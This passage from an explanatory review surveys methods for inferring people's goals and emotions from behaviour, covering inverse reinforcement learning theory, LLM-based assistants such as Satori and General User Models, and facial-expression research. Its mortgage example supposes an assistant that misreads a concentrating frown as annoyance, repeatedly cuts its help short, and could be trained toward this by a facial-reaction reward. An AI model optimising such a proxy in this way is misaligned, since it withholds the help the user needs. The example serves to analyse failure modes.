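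Ziebart's formula looks like Boltzmann rationality, but it compares whole routes, while the earlier formula compares one action at a time. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The earlier formula, applied at each junction, gives the route that starts on its own road a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Ziebart's formula gives each route a third. The two formulas can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same journey.

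The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given the start and end of a trip, their model predicted a route that overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and another model that chose action by action achieved 77.3%. The improvement is modest, considering that the drivers were professionals and the model was given a map of every road and the destination of each trip.

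The taxi work also separates intent from preference. The destination changes with every trip, while the researchers assumed that the preference weights stay the same. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, published the same year, Ziebart and colleagues used a model of drivers' preferences to infer destinations from partly completed routes. An ambient assistant could likewise learn over many mornings how someone likes to make coffee, then use this to interpret what they are doing today.

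Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program can perform nearly as well as the expert it observes without recovering the expert's true reward function. Finding that function may therefore not matter much when a machine takes over the expert's job. It may matter more for an assistant, which does things that the person it observes never does, such as interrupting them. Recordings of someone making coffee alone don't show how they weigh a useful tip against an unwanted interruption.

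### Treating other behaviour as evidence

People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm aside, switching it off or telling it to avoid the rug. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all of these as choices. To interpret one, a program needs to know what else the person could have done, which is the choice set. It also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot might do. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before:

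P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β · reward of what the choice leads to)

For example, someone who presses a robot's off switch could instead have done nothing and let the robot carry on. The program should infer that the person probably preferred the robot to stop where it was, and so lower its estimate of how good its plan was. Without this inference, pressing the switch would still stop the robot that time, but the program would learn nothing from it.

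Inferring a goal this way is difficult because nobody observes the choice set. Suppose the coffee drinker takes off the glasses while the assistant is talking. If they were choosing between hearing the assistant and not hearing it, they didn't want its advice. But steam may have fogged the lenses. Then they were choosing between seeing and not seeing, and their choice had nothing to do with the advice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the wrong choice set leads to worse inferences. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

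The framework makes it easy to combine different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their likelihoods. This is correct only if the signals are independent once the reward function is known. In the coffee example, the pause and the look at the tank are two parts of one event. If the assistant counted them as separate evidence, each with likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that the wearer wants an instruction would rise from 0.51 to 0.70, although the assistant had learned nothing new. An assistant with more sensors would make this mistake more often.

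Evidence can even come from things people did before the assistant arrived. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door. The shortest path runs through a vase, which Alice forgot to mention. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. That would be unlikely if she didn't care about it, so the robot should go round it.

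Their algorithm works through the different ways Alice could have behaved in the past and finds which reward functions would make the present state of the room likely. In small simulated worlds, a robot using it learned to spare the vase. The robot also learned to pick apples without instruction, because there were two apples in a basket that had started out empty. But when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot walked straight through it. Two simpler methods, which only penalised certain kinds of change, avoided the vase.

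Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot knew exactly how its world worked, and the researchers had chosen the features that might matter. A real assistant that sees a full water tank would have to work out whether its user filled it this morning or someone else did yesterday.

### Letting a language model guess

All these methods require someone to specify the possible goals or features, the available actions and the behaviour model. This is feasible for a maze or a road network, but nobody has done it for an ordinary kitchen. Recent assistants avoid this specification by showing a language model what is happening and asking it what the person wants.

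Li, Turakhia and colleagues (2025), in *Satori*, built such an assistant for the HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays text and pictures on the wearer's view. They organised it around an older theory from philosophy and psychology, which explains behaviour by a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. In Satori, "desire" means the overall task, such as making coffee, and "intention" means the next step, such as grinding the beans. (Both fall under intent as described earlier.)

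To infer the user's desire, the system sends one camera frame per second to GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, and prompts it to identify what the user is doing and where. The system then finds a matching task in a database, and a language model divides the task into steps. To predict the next step, the model analyses the task and its plan, proposes likely actions, and rejects those that need objects that aren't in view. The system prompts the model to write out each of these stages, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

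The researchers had no way of measuring what the wearer believed, so Satori's "belief" component holds the system's own information: the scene, the objects in view and a log of completed steps. If the camera shows that the tank is empty but the wearer hasn't noticed, Satori has nowhere to record the wearer's mistake. The maze model is simplified in the same way. This is awkward for an assistant, because people often need help precisely when they have missed something.

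In early tests in household settings, GPT-4V identified the task correctly 85% of the time. The researchers thought this too low to act on, so Satori asks the wearer to confirm the task before giving instructions. It also asks before moving on to a new step, since one missed step could throw off all the later ones. In a study with 16 people and four tasks, including making coffee, participants rated its guidance about as highly as guidance prepared by professional designers and triggered by a hidden experimenter. That is a demanding comparison, although a study this small could miss a moderate difference. In all four tasks, participants were also following step-by-step instructions, which makes their next step easier to guess.

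General User Models (GUMs) do not use a list of tasks. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that observes everything a person does on their computer and records its conclusions as a collection of sentences. Horvitz also worked on Lumière, which used a Bayesian network instead.

A vision model first turns screenshots into a written description of what is on the screen and what the user is doing. A language model, Llama 3.3, then writes an explanation of what this might mean, followed by a proposition about the user and a confidence score from 1 to 10. When a related proposition already exists, the model receives the old and new propositions with their evidence and writes a revised version. In one of the paper's examples, the GUM had recorded that the first author periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing and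 that he had sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. The model revised these to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

Shaikh and colleagues tested the method on 18 people, who each supplied their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. Participants rated 76% as true, including every proposition with a confidence of 10. Versions without the retrieval or revision steps were about as accurate. The researchers point out that a model can be accurate simply by sticking to obvious statements. Many of the propositions also describe lasting traits, for example that someone is probably a frequent traveller. The 76% therefore doesn't measure how well a GUM infers what a person is trying to do at a given moment.

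They also measured calibration, which is how well the confidence scores match the proportion of propositions that are true. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could revise propositions but not search for related ones. The researchers call the full system well calibrated. Most of its error came from too little confidence, which they consider safer than too much.

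The Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 or so that a system would get by giving every proposition a confidence of 76%. In a second study, five people let the software observe their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79%, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a system would get by giving every proposition a confidence of 50%. Here too the error came from underconfidence, so rescaling the confidence scores might fix much of it. Without rescaling, an assistant shouldn't treat a confidence of 0.6 as a 60% chance.

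The GUM assigned high confidence to some wrong propositions. One participant found that it had inferred an interest of theirs from a phishing email, a fraudulent message they had only received. The researchers had asked participants to skip propositions that violated their privacy, and this complaint came up among those cases, so the accuracy figures may not include it. A person would rarely make this mistake, because receiving an email isn't something the recipient does. Inverse planning methods start from a person's actions, so they have to separate what the person did from what merely happened to them. A GUM receives everything on the screen or in the inbox as one body of text, so the language model has to infer which parts reflect the user's own choices.

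### What is lost when nobody writes the behaviour model down

The language model can infer a wider range of goals, including ones no one could have listed in advance. In the screen study, the software planned a house move for one participant after working out who the roommate was, what they could afford and when they had to leave, although half of the messages between them weren't in English. The drawback is that nobody can read or change the behaviour model directly.

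In the coffee example, the behaviour model was a column of numbers. If a developer found that people checking their work pause as often as people who want an instruction, they could change the 0.3 to 0.6. The probabilities after the pause would then be 0.36 for wanting an instruction, 0.60 for checking and 0.04 for distraction, so the assistant's best guess would change to checking. A developer who finds the same fault in Satori can reword the prompt or add an example, but has to run the system again to find out what else has changed.

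Bayes' rule also requires that if checking becomes more probable, the other explanations become less so. A GUM scores each proposition separately, so the scores of rival explanations need not add up to one. A GUM could record with a confidence of 0.6 that the wearer wants the next instruction, without ever having scored the possibility that they are checking the tank. Anyone reading the entry would see no sign of the alternative.

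The ice cream example shows another loss. With stated likelihoods, the rule determines how far a second piece of evidence should raise the probability. The GUM went from two scores of 6 to a 10, and it also changed the claim from looking at recipes to being distracted by them. That may well be right, and the author seems happy to admit it, but there is no calculation to check. The model also generated the written explanation beside the proposition, which may leave out whatever determined the score.

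A written model can also be wrong, and precise numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, but people can find the error. Developers could get some of this advantage by asking a language model to list the possible goals and estimate the likelihoods, then doing the arithmetic outside it. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on top of the GUM, already decides whether to interrupt this way, using a formula to combine the language model's numbers. The likelihoods would still be guesses, but developers could test them. For example, they could test the statement "people checking their work pause like this 30% of the time" by recording people who are checking their work.

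## Why inferring goals from behaviour goes wrong

A developer could correct one number in the coffee example by recording people as they check their work and measuring how often they pause. Other mistakes would remain however much the developer recorded. Two different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour, in which case the developer can't tell them apart from the footage. An assistant can also infer the wrong goal by assuming that people act more sensibly than they do, considered options they never noticed, knew things they didn't, or must have been pursuing one of the goals on its list.

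### Different wants behind the same behaviour

A reward function is unidentifiable when others explain the behaviour equally well. This is often harmless. For example, someone who values coffee at 10 and tea at 5 will choose coffee as often as someone who values them at 100 and 50 but is less sensitive to differences in value, with a β ten times lower. An assistant can't tell these two people apart, but it doesn't need to, because both prefer coffee.

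*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much ambiguity remains when the observer has the right behaviour model and unlimited data. Under Boltzmann rationality and a later version of Ziebart's maximum-entropy model, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank every possible policy in the same order, so an assistant could use any of them.

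The result is weaker if the behaviour model assumes that people always choose the best option. The reward functions that fit the behaviour then have the same best policy but can rank the other policies differently. Someone who drinks coffee every morning hasn't shown whether they would prefer tea or nothing if the coffee ran out.

Even the stronger guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a coffee machine has a faulty frother, so the cappuccino button produces thick foam half the time and thin foam the other half. Every morning, the owner presses it instead of the espresso button. They may value thick foam at 10 and thin foam at 0, or the other way round. Both give a cappuccino an average value of 5, so both lead to the same choice. Once the owner repairs the frother, an assistant making the coffee has to choose between thick and thin foam, but months of records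 don't show which the owner prefers.

Skalse and Abate proved that any change in how actions lead to results, however small, can cause this problem. After any such change, some pairs of reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well rank all policies in opposite orders.

The same is true of the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 can brew coffee straight away or rinse the machine first. Add 90 to the reward for rinsing and subtract 100 from the reward for brewing after a rinse. The subtraction comes one step later, so it counts as 90 and the two changes cancel out. Both versions of the reward function therefore predict the same behaviour. But if the assistant plans with a discount factor of 0.95, the subtraction counts as 95, and rinsing looks 5 points worse than it would under the original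 rewards. If the changes were 9,000 and 10,000 instead, it would look 500 points worse.

This matters for ambient assistants because their help changes the environment. An assistant can finish a step faster than its user, or take one the user never could, so it will often apply its inferences under new conditions.

These worst-case results establish that troublesome reward functions exist, but few people's preferences include a bonus of 9,000 for rinsing a coffee machine and an equal penalty a moment later. A developer with good reason to expect simple preferences can exclude such functions, and Skalse and Abate sketch how their analysis would apply to a restricted set. They also cite Cao and colleagues, who showed that observing behaviour in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Observing the owner use a working frother for one morning would show which foam they prefer, and so would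 asking them.

### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Someone writing a report picks up their phone every few minutes. They may want the breaks, or they may be giving in to a habit they dislike. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that questions of this kind can't be answered from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. If π is the policy, then:

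p(R) = π

The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation (the policy π) and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. This is one equation with two unknowns. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but tell the observer nothing useful:

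- The planner produces the same policy whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always zero. The writer picks up the phone but doesn't want anything.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. The writer is perfectly rational and wants every single interruption.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The writer hates picking up the phone and unfailingly does what they hate.

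Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for a pair that fits can also generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

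A sensible pair probably needs a longer program because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people offer to pay, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include the strength of each such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but leave it as a conjecture.

They did prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible pair from its opposite. Take any pair that fits, reverse the sign of the reward function, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and needs hardly any extra code. An observer guided by simplicity therefore has no reason to prefer "wants coffee and usually gets it" to "wants to avoid coffee and usually fails". (This holds for any programming language in which such basic operations are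 short. Someone could design a strange language where it fails.)

A more realistic example comes from poker. Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money and, going by the odds, think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These goals are opposites here, but her call fits either one, depending on how she judges Bob's hand. Watching her play other hands would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that drawing conclusions from those hands already requires many assumptions about how people think.

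To fix this, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, since with β above zero it rules out the writer who always does what they hate most.

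Shared assumptions easily rule out the absurd explanations, but they are less useful when an assistant has to decide whether the phone is a pleasure or a lapse, because people disagree about such questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values.

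The General User Model inferred from screenshots that a user was "regularly distracted" by ice cream recipes. The screenshots showed that he looked at recipes, but not that he would rather have been working.

### When the behaviour model is wrong

Assumptions about how people act can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. Suppose the coffee drinker habitually pauses while checking the machine, so the likelihood of a pause is 0.6, but the assistant still uses 0.3. After one pause, the assistant should favour checking over wanting an instruction, by 0.60 to 0.36, but it slightly favours wanting an instruction.

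More evidence makes this error worse. If the person pauses three times during one long check, and the assistant treats the pauses as independent, it raises its estimate of the probability that the person wants an instruction to 0.83. With the right likelihood, checking would still be the most probable explanation, at 0.62. A habit biases the inference in the same direction every time, so the errors don't cancel out as random errors tend to.

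Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in a behaviour model are tolerable. With Boltzmann rationality, a wrong value of β is tolerable because the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. The model can have other errors and still identify the best policies, as long as people do the best thing more often than anything else in each situation and do everything else at least occasionally. A habit can break this condition. If the coffee drinker pauses at that point more often than they do anything else, although pausing gains them nothing, the observer will infer that they value the pause.

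The result about β assumes unlimited data, but an assistant deciding whether to speak may have seen only one pause. With so little data, a wrong β can make the assistant far too confident, even if the same error might not matter after months of observation.

Other errors can remain serious however much data the observer has. To infer a reward function, the observer has to make assumptions about how actions lead to results and how heavily the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate proved that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, they can't guarantee that the error in the inferred reward function is below 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1, which is very large. A model that assumes people always choose optimally tolerates no errors. In a shorter paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even a tiny fault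 in the behaviour model can produce a badly wrong reward function.

In any behaviour model where small changes to the reward function produce small changes in behaviour, slightly misreading the behaviour can also completely reverse the inferred preferences. The proof relies on cases where people hardly care about the choice, which makes the result less worrying. If someone barely minds which mug they use, a few misread video frames could reverse the inferred preference, but bringing them the wrong mug would do little harm.

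Developers can reduce these errors by improving the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who tried many models of human irrationality and confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the model became more accurate, which is encouraging because the theorems only rule out a guarantee. Developers could also learn the behaviour model from data, but one attempt that Skalse and Abate describe ran into significant practical difficulties.

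The owner of a new coffee machine is still learning to use it, which makes their goals harder to infer. Most methods assume that people already act almost optimally, so they treat a beginner's mistakes as evidence of what the beginner wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve. The learner's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero in one version, and the learner's behaviour gradually approaches Boltzmann rationality in the other. The researchers prove guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. An assistant that handles only practised behaviour will do worst with beginners, who are also the people most likely to need help.

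### Options the person didn't have

An assistant can also be wrong about what else the person could have done (the choice set). *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines how much harm this does.

In their main example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheap and has more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Smart glasses could easily make this mistake, because their camera records the whole shelf, including what the wearer overlooked.

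The researchers simulated several kinds of mismatch, 24 of each, in small grid worlds where a robot had to reach a goal and could run into lava. They measured how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its plan. But the average loss was 0.23 when the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus a better one, and 2.06 when it contained a better option but left out some of the real ones. The largest loss in the latter case was 24.7.

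Such large losses occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, because the robot then infers the opposite of what they want. Suppose an office has two kinds of coffee capsule left, both bitter, and someone takes the less bitter one. The shop no longer sells the other kind. An assistant that assumes the person chose from the shop's current range, in which this capsule is the bitterest, will conclude that they like bitter coffee. If it had included the discontinued capsule among the options, it would also have treated the choice as evidence that they avoid bitterness.

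Some mismatches between the options a person has and the options a robot assumes they have do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the gains and losses cancel out if the person would have made the same choice from either set and the robot is as likely to assume too many options as too few. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many.

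They therefore suggest that designers err towards a large choice set and have the robot check unlikely combinations with the person. The peanut example shows a limit to the first suggestion, because the robot's mistake there was to include an option the shopper hadn't noticed. Checking seems safer, but the researchers left it for future work. They also tested only simulated people, whose choice sets they mostly generated at random. Real people will overlook options in more regular ways, such as missing products with dull packaging.

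### False beliefs and temptation

People can also be wrong about an option they know about. Someone who presses "brew" when the water tank is empty presumably thinks it is full. An observer that assumes they know the tank is empty would have to infer that they want to run the machine dry, or that they press buttons at random.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together. The main bias it covers is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + kd, and k is higher for more impatient people. If k is 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, they change their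 mind and take the $100.

In the researchers' example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. This makes little sense if she always acts on one fixed ranking, because if she had wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. The model can explain her behaviour as that of someone who prefers the café but fails to foresee how tempting the doughnuts will be up close. Beth has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

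The model also inferred, with a probability of 0.59, that someone preferred the café even though two of their three journeys ended at a doughnut shop and only one ended at the café, by the long route. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that they preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the café trip as noise.

The person may also have taken the long route because they were heading for a noodle shop on the way and didn't know it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked volunteers to explain a journey like this, false beliefs were among the most common explanations, and the model gave them a high probability too. Allowing for mistaken beliefs therefore made the model more realistic, but it also added an explanation that a simpler model would leave out. An assistant that allows for more kinds of error needs more evidence to choose between the possible explanations.

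Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people which place the person in the three journeys preferred. Of these, 54% chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. On average, this agrees with the model's 0.59, as the researchers say, but the volunteers were split almost evenly, so the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann rely on didn't settle even this simple case. The person is a figure in a maze with no real preference, so the experiment could test only whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either are correct.

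An assistant should therefore keep separate records of what the wearer probably knows and what the camera captures. Satori, the headset assistant described earlier, doesn't do this.

### Goals missing from the list

Suppose the coffee drinker stops and starts unscrewing the back of the machine. The assistant still has to divide all the probability among its three explanations, even though none of them is right. It might give this action a likelihood of 0.01 under wanting an instruction, 0.01 under checking and 0.005 under distraction. With the original priors, the posterior probabilities are 0.33, 0.56 and 0.11. This looks like ordinary uncertainty in which checking is the most likely explanation, although the action was very unlikely under all three.

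The sum before the final division is only 0.009 here, compared with 0.35 for the pause. A sum this low is a clue that a goal is missing, but it isn't proof, because any particular action is improbable when a person could do many things.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses β, which measures how reliably the person chooses well, to detect when the right goal is missing from the list of possible goals. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it for each possible goal, together with the reward function. If the right goal is on the list, the behaviour will look fairly efficient under that goal and the estimated β will be high. If it isn't, the person will seem to be acting almost at random under every goal, and β will be low for all of them. The method has to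 keep the overall size of the rewards fixed, because otherwise larger rewards with a lower β would predict the same behaviour.

They illustrate this with a robot arm that learned to carry a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three possible goals: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot identified this goal and estimated a high β. It identified the same goal from a real person's slightly clumsy demonstration, but estimated a lower β. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't one of the goals it considered, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the goals and gave the most weight to the lowest values of β.

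A robot that detects this can stop and ask what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that in some settings it could ignore a correction it can't explain. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but it seems a poor rule for an ambient assistant. The corrections an assistant can't explain are likely to concern things its designers forgot, which are the things it most needs to learn.

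The method can also fail to detect that the person's real goal is missing from its list. If a listed goal happens to fit the behaviour fairly well, the mismatch looks like slight clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the range of possible goals grows, and that only much more input from the person can then reveal the problem. Their own tests used short lists of goals and a robot arm. A low β is a good reason to doubt the current guess, but it doesn't identify what is wrong, since a beginner, or someone who thinks the tank is full, will also seem to act inefficiently.

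### How far this applies to language models

Skalse and Abate's results concern a single person with a fixed policy, a finite set of situations and actions, and an observer that infers a complete reward function from unlimited data. An assistant built on a language model might instead see two minutes of video and produce the sentence "wants the next instruction". None of these theorems is about language models, so they don't show whether a small change in the kitchen will make this sentence badly wrong.

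Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem fits even less well. Their observer has only the person's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. A language model has also learned from a large amount of text in which people describe what they wanted, what they regretted and what they thought of other people's choices. It has probably picked up many normative assumptions this way, which would explain why it doesn't conclude that coffee drinkers hate coffee. But those assumptions come from the people who wrote the text and from later training, and the person wearing the glasses may not share them.

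If two different wants would lead to the same recording, no observer can tell from the recording alone which one the person has. A more capable model can make a better guess about which want is more common, but it must still rely on something other than the recording to choose between them.

Bobu and colleagues' warning about large sets of goals may matter more for language models than for robots. A language model can come up with a plausible purpose for almost any behaviour, including unscrewing a coffee machine, so a bad fit may never become apparent. The model's confidence score can't replace β unless someone has tested whether the score falls when the true goal is one the model hasn't thought of.

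Some errors in the studies described earlier resemble the failures in this section. For example, the gaze-aware reading assistant sometimes mistook rereading for difficulty, which is a fault in the behaviour model. But these studies measured how often the systems were right or how useful people found them, and weren't designed to distinguish between causes of error.

A controlled test could check whether a model accounts for people's beliefs. Researchers could film someone pausing at a coffee machine with an empty tank, once when the person has just looked into the tank and once when they haven't. The empty tank would be visible on camera both times. A model that accounts for what people know should be more likely to infer that the person is about to fetch water in the first case and that they are waiting for coffee in the second. If its answer stayed the same, it would be treating everything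 visible on camera as something the person knows.

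## Misreading emotion from face, voice and body

An assistant that can't tell from a pause whether someone is stuck might look at their face. If they look annoyed, the help so far may have been poor. Researchers call a person's felt emotional state "affect". Reading affect from a face, a voice or a pulse is another inference from behaviour, so it has the same weaknesses as inferring a goal, and a few of its own.

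### A frown over a mortgage

Suppose someone is using a spreadsheet to work out the monthly payment on a $200,000 mortgage over 25 years at 6% a year. An assistant on their laptop, with access to the webcam, is explaining the payment function. The spreadsheet shows a payment of $12,000 a month, which can't be right. The person lowers their eyebrows, narrows their eyes and leans towards the screen.

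The assistant's software first detects the movements. Many researchers describe these with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which gives each visible movement a number. Lowering the brow is number 4 and tightening the eyelids is number 7. The software then names an emotion, in this case "annoyed". The assistant's prompt includes an instruction to simplify its help for annoyed users, so the assistant cuts the rest of its explanation to one sentence, which tells the person to enter the rate, the number of payments and the loan.

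But the person is concentrating. They have entered the yearly interest rate where the function needs the monthly one, and the correct payment is about $1,290. The assistant was about to explain this when it shortened its help. The person keeps frowning, so the assistant simplifies again. When they give up and their face relaxes, the assistant may treat this as a sign that simplifying worked. If the developer also uses facial reactions as a training reward, later versions will simplify more often.

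The label would have been little use even if it had been right. The assistant also needs to know what the emotion is about, because someone annoyed at this point may be annoyed with the assistant, the bank or themselves, and each calls for a different response. Appraisal theory holds that emotions come from how people evaluate events, for instance as new, unpleasant or important to their goals. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which these evaluations directly produce parts of an expression, so that an observer can work back from the face to the evaluation. An assistant that could do this might learn that something had gone badly for the person, but it would still have to read the spreadsheet to find out what.

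Of the three tasks, software is best at detecting movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. On everyday images, accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 competition, though later programs have probably improved on that. Inferring emotions from movements is less well founded. FACS itself has no codes for emotions, and *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of reactions to consumer products, found that researchers inferred emotions from the codes inconsistently. A model that labels a whole image "annoyed" makes the same inference without recording which movements led to the label.

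### How often people make the expected face

Developers of several automatic tools have taken it for granted that faces show what people feel, as Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, point out. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this assumption, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They set four criteria that a face has to meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it. For a scowl and anger, these are:

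- Reliability: angry people usually scowl.
- Specificity: people who aren't angry rarely scowl.
- Generalisability: both of these hold across different studies and populations.
- Validity: the people in the studies really were angry, preferably according to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

They counted rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. An analysis they cite, which pooled 76 studies and 4,487 people, found that the expected facial expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, which counts as weak. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was also weak, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

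Specificity matters most to an assistant that relies only on the face, and researchers know least about it, because most studies didn't report how often the face appeared without the emotion. The Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is supposed to show real happiness, but in one study only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters produced one, all while interacting with someone. The smile depended more on having an audience than on how happy the winners said they were. A person working alone with an assistant may therefore show less than they would among friends.

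People come much closer to the expected faces when researchers ask them to pose an emotion. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posed faces may partly reflect what people believe about expressions. Software trained on posed faces would then learn those beliefs.

### The defenders' reply

In a later version of their pooled analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence at 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they included partial ones, with a correlation of 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

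*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment on their paper, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology. It also objects to the exclusion of some studies, such as those of amusement from the main analysis of happiness, and argues that including more studies would have shown a stronger link.

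The two papers disagree mainly about what to compare the numbers with. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence for a theory that emotions and facial expressions are connected. But differences in emotion then account for about 9% of the differences in expression, which is weak evidence for an assistant that has to judge one face on one occasion.

Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions evolved with their own signals, also argue that critics test too narrow a version of it. *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says* (2019), a reply to other critics, objects to their focus on the faces of six emotions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct face, but point to signals in the voice, gaze, head movements and touch, and to how expressions unfold over time. *Mapping the Passions* also proposes going beyond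 the six categories. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, and it suggests that video with sound should be more informative than a photograph. But it doesn't support software that assigns one of six or seven labels to a single frame. It also doesn't help with jealousy, envy or regret, which appear to have no distinct facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

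### Context and personal baselines

Another reply is that people don't read faces in isolation, so an assistant should use the situation and what it knows about the person. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, volunteers rated photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, and their ratings changed when they could also read the scenario. The actors' faces matched the emotion with even moderate reliability and specificity for only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise), so the volunteers needed the context. It is harder to say whether the context made them more accurate, because the study measured what people inferred from acted scenes.

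Bayes' rule shows how much a personal baseline could help. Suppose people at a spreadsheet are annoyed 10% of the time, concentrating 60% and doing something else 30%, and that they frown during 22% of annoyed moments, 10% of concentrating ones and 2% of the rest. The 22% is the average from the pooled studies, and the other numbers are invented. A frown then raises the probability of annoyance from 10% to 25%, a real association of the kind the defenders describe, but the person is still much more likely to be concentrating (68%).

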